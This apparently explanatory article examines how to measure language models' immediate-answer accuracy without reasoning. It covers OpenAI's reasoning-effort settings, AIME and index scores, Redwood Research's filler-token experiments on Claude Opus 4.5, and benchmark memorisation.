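GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. All three default to "medium", so a tester has to request "none". GPT-6.2 Sol rejects "none", as do OpenAI's strongest models, so they can't be tested at that setting. OpenAI seems to be phasing out "minimal", since it tells developers who used that setting on older models to start with "low" on GPT-6.

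Two developers give conflicting reports on whether "none" works as described. The forum post *Reasoning_effort: "none" is not being respected (gpt 5.1)* describes eight requests to GPT-5.1, each with a limit of 100 tokens. All eight replies were empty, and the usage record showed 800 reasoning tokens, the entire allowance. But in *Need "reasoning: false" option for GPT-5*, Safa reports that the setting "works perfectly" in a translation product. The first case may have been a temporary fault, but it is still a good reason to check the token count of every reply.

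It also shows why a tight token limit can't replace a forced answer. If a model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, it returns nothing, and OpenAI warns developers that this can happen.

### Working in the visible reply

Even with no hidden reasoning, a model can work through a problem in its visible answer, as Qwen3 does in no-think mode. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends asking GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort to start its final answer with a brief explanation, and reports that this improves performance on harder tasks. For GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to "none", OpenAI found that asking the model to think carefully before using an external tool could improve accuracy.

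A separate setting, verbosity, controls the length of the visible reply. It defaults to medium at every reasoning effort, so a developer who changes only the effort may well get a worked solution before the answer. Scores from such replies measure accuracy on short free responses, not on immediate answers.

### Scores at minimal effort

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested GPT-5 at all four effort levels. The company's *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) combines eight evaluations, including AIME and MMLU-Pro, into a single index. GPT-5 scored 68 at high effort, 67 at medium, 64 at low and 44 at minimal. Artificial Analysis describes the minimal-effort score as close to GPT-4.1's.

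GPT-5 used 82 million output tokens to complete the evaluations at high effort. At minimal effort it used 3.5 million, substantially fewer than GPT-4.1. MMLU-Pro alone has about 12,000 questions, so if Artificial Analysis ran all of them, GPT-5 wrote fewer than 300 tokens per question on average, which still leaves room for several lines of working. We can't infer from this average how much the model wrote on the AIME problems.

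The index mixes mathematics with other subjects, and the nearest comparison for mathematics alone involves the smaller GPT-5 mini. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 mini (minimal)* reprints Artificial Analysis's AIME 2025 score for that model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) has scores for the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-5 also include a score "without thinking".

| Model | Setting | AIME 2025 | Tester |
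|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | not a reasoning model | 40.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 46.7% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5 mini | high | 91.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.1 | not a reasoning model | 46.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | "without thinking" | 61.9% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | high | 94.6% | OpenAI |

GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-4.1 mini is about two problems out of 30, and the scores come from different testers, who may have used different prompts. Gaps of this size are unreliable even when one company runs both tests. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 mini scored 35.0% on HMMT, a competition organised by students at Harvard and MIT, while the larger GPT-4.1 scored 28.9%. The reprint also contains errors, such as an MMLU-Pro score of 775%, which should evidently be 77.5%.

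OpenAI does not list prompts or reply lengths with its scores, but these models were free to show their working and probably did. He et al. found that Qwen3-32B solved no AIME problems when forced to answer after an empty thinking block.

It is also unclear which model scored 61.9%. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a system of several models, with a router that sends each question to either a reasoning model or a non-reasoning one. OpenAI states that the non-reasoning model is different from GPT-5 at minimal effort. If the non-reasoning model scored 61.9%, the 33-point gap to the score at high effort is a difference between two models, not the effect of switching reasoning off in one.

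Even less evidence is available for the "none" setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) claims that GPT-5.1 without reasoning beats GPT-5 at minimal effort on coding, following instructions and using tools. The announcement's mathematics scores are for high effort, at which GPT-5.1 scores 94.0% on AIME 2025 and GPT-5 scores 94.6%. OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models gives no mathematics scores at "none" either.

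### Why these are not matched pairs

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may differ in every training step, whereas a matched pair differs in only one. OpenAI has not published either model's size, number of layers or pretraining data, or said whether the two share a base model. Differences in any of these could affect immediate-answer accuracy. Suppose GPT-5 has a better base model that would have scored 50 on the index without reasoning RL, and RL lowered its score by six points. GPT-5 would then score 44, the same as if RL had no effect on a base model as good as GPT-4.1's.

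OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5 specifically for low-effort use. It describes the model at minimal effort as "better tuned for developers" than ChatGPT's non-reasoning model. Training on short replies could reverse accuracy losses from reasoning RL, as Alibaba's fusion stage may have done for Qwen3. Comparing GPT-5 at "minimal" with GPT-5.1 at "none" has the same weakness, because OpenAI added the "none" setting and also changed how it trained GPT-5.1 to reason.

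The comparison is still useful for choosing between products, since a developer who moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 at minimal effort could expect short responses of similar quality for fewer tokens. It also makes it unlikely that OpenAI's training as a whole badly damaged the model's ability to reply without long reasoning. But it doesn't isolate the effect of RL, or measure how accurate either model is when it isn't allowed to write any working.

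The 20-point gap between minimal and low effort is more reliable, since Artificial Analysis describes both as settings of a single GPT-5 endpoint. A modest amount of reasoning evidently helps GPT-5 a lot, but a gap like this doesn't show whether RL raised or lowered immediate accuracy.

### Filler tokens and repeated problems

Redwood Research's test of Claude Opus 4.5 comes much closer to measuring immediate answers. The prompt gives ten example problems, each followed only by its answer, and then the test problem. Anthropic's models let the tester write the start of the reply, so Redwood Research began it with "Answer:" and the model had to continue from there. For models without this feature, Redwood Research put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message.

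Redwood Research then added text to the user's message, either by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem or by including the problem several times. The model reads this text but doesn't write it, so its reply is still an immediate answer. (In the multiplication experiment with Qwen3-235B, the model wrote the filler itself.) The added tokens give the network more positions to compute at in parallel, but no more layers.

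| Text added to the message | Opus 4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| Repeated dots | 50% |
| 300 words of placeholder Latin | 51% |
| The problem, repeated | 51% |

When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the same problems.

The effect came from the filler itself rather than from the instructions, which told the model that the filler was there to give it extra space to process the problem. Redwood Research tried other wordings, and they made almost no difference. Nobody has established what the model does with the filler. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the extra text may help only with that part.

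All the scores in the table come from the same weights, so training, including RL, can't explain the differences between them. The benefit also doesn't seem to depend on reasoning RL, because the earliest model to gain measurably was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released before OpenAI's o1. Redwood Research tested many models, but didn't test any single model both before and after reasoning RL.

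The six-point difference is twice the fall that He and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B during RL, so a comparison of checkpoints before and after RL needs the same prompt for both. Even that may not be enough, because models respond differently to extra text. Weaker models such as Qwen3-235B benefited more reliably from repetition than from filler. If RL changed how well a model uses repeated text, its immediate accuracy could rise with one prompt and stay the same with another. A careful tester would therefore run both versions of the prompt at every checkpoint.

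In this study, comparing the two results on each problem gives much stronger evidence of a gain than comparing the overall scores. Redwood Research made the per-problem comparison on 907 problems and obtained a p-value of 4 in 10 million, equivalent to about five standard errors. That p-value would be consistent with roughly 80 newly solved problems and 30 newly missed ones. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the six-point gain is only about 2.6 standard errors.

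### Memorised competition problems

Redwood Research assembled its own problems because Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of the usual ones. The model gave correct immediate answers 80% to 90% of the time on the MATH benchmark and on past problems from AIME and the easier AMC competitions. Its accuracy was unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, whereas a model that was calculating the answers would do worse on harder ones.

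About 600 of the replacement problems come from MATHCOUNTS, an American competition for middle schools, and about 250 from Hungarian high school competitions. Around 40 come from an HMMT held after the model's training data ended. Accuracy on the replacement problems fell smoothly as difficulty rose, as one would expect if the model had memorised few of them. Some of the older problems were probably in the training data, though usually without the answer right next to them.

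If Opus 4.5 is typical, a commercial model's strict score on MATH-500 or AIME would mostly measure memorization. Open models may have the same problem to a lesser degree, since their immediate-answer scores on MATH-500 are much lower.

### The missing measurement

A tester could use Redwood Research's prompt to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra with their reasoning effort set to "none". Each problem should go in a new request, because some of OpenAI's recent models can reuse hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation, and GPT-5.6 does so by default. The tester should also leave "pro" mode off, because it makes the model do more work on each question and OpenAI treats it as independent of reasoning effort.

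OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities at every reasoning effort level except "none", which implies that the probabilities are available at that setting. A tester could then record how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, and so detect smaller changes than by counting right and wrong answers.

These results would give a strict ranking of products, but they would not isolate the effect of reasoning RL, because the models would still differ in everything that OpenAI keeps private. Isolating that effect requires giving the same immediate-answer test to one commercial model just before and just after its reasoning RL, and only the developers have those checkpoints.
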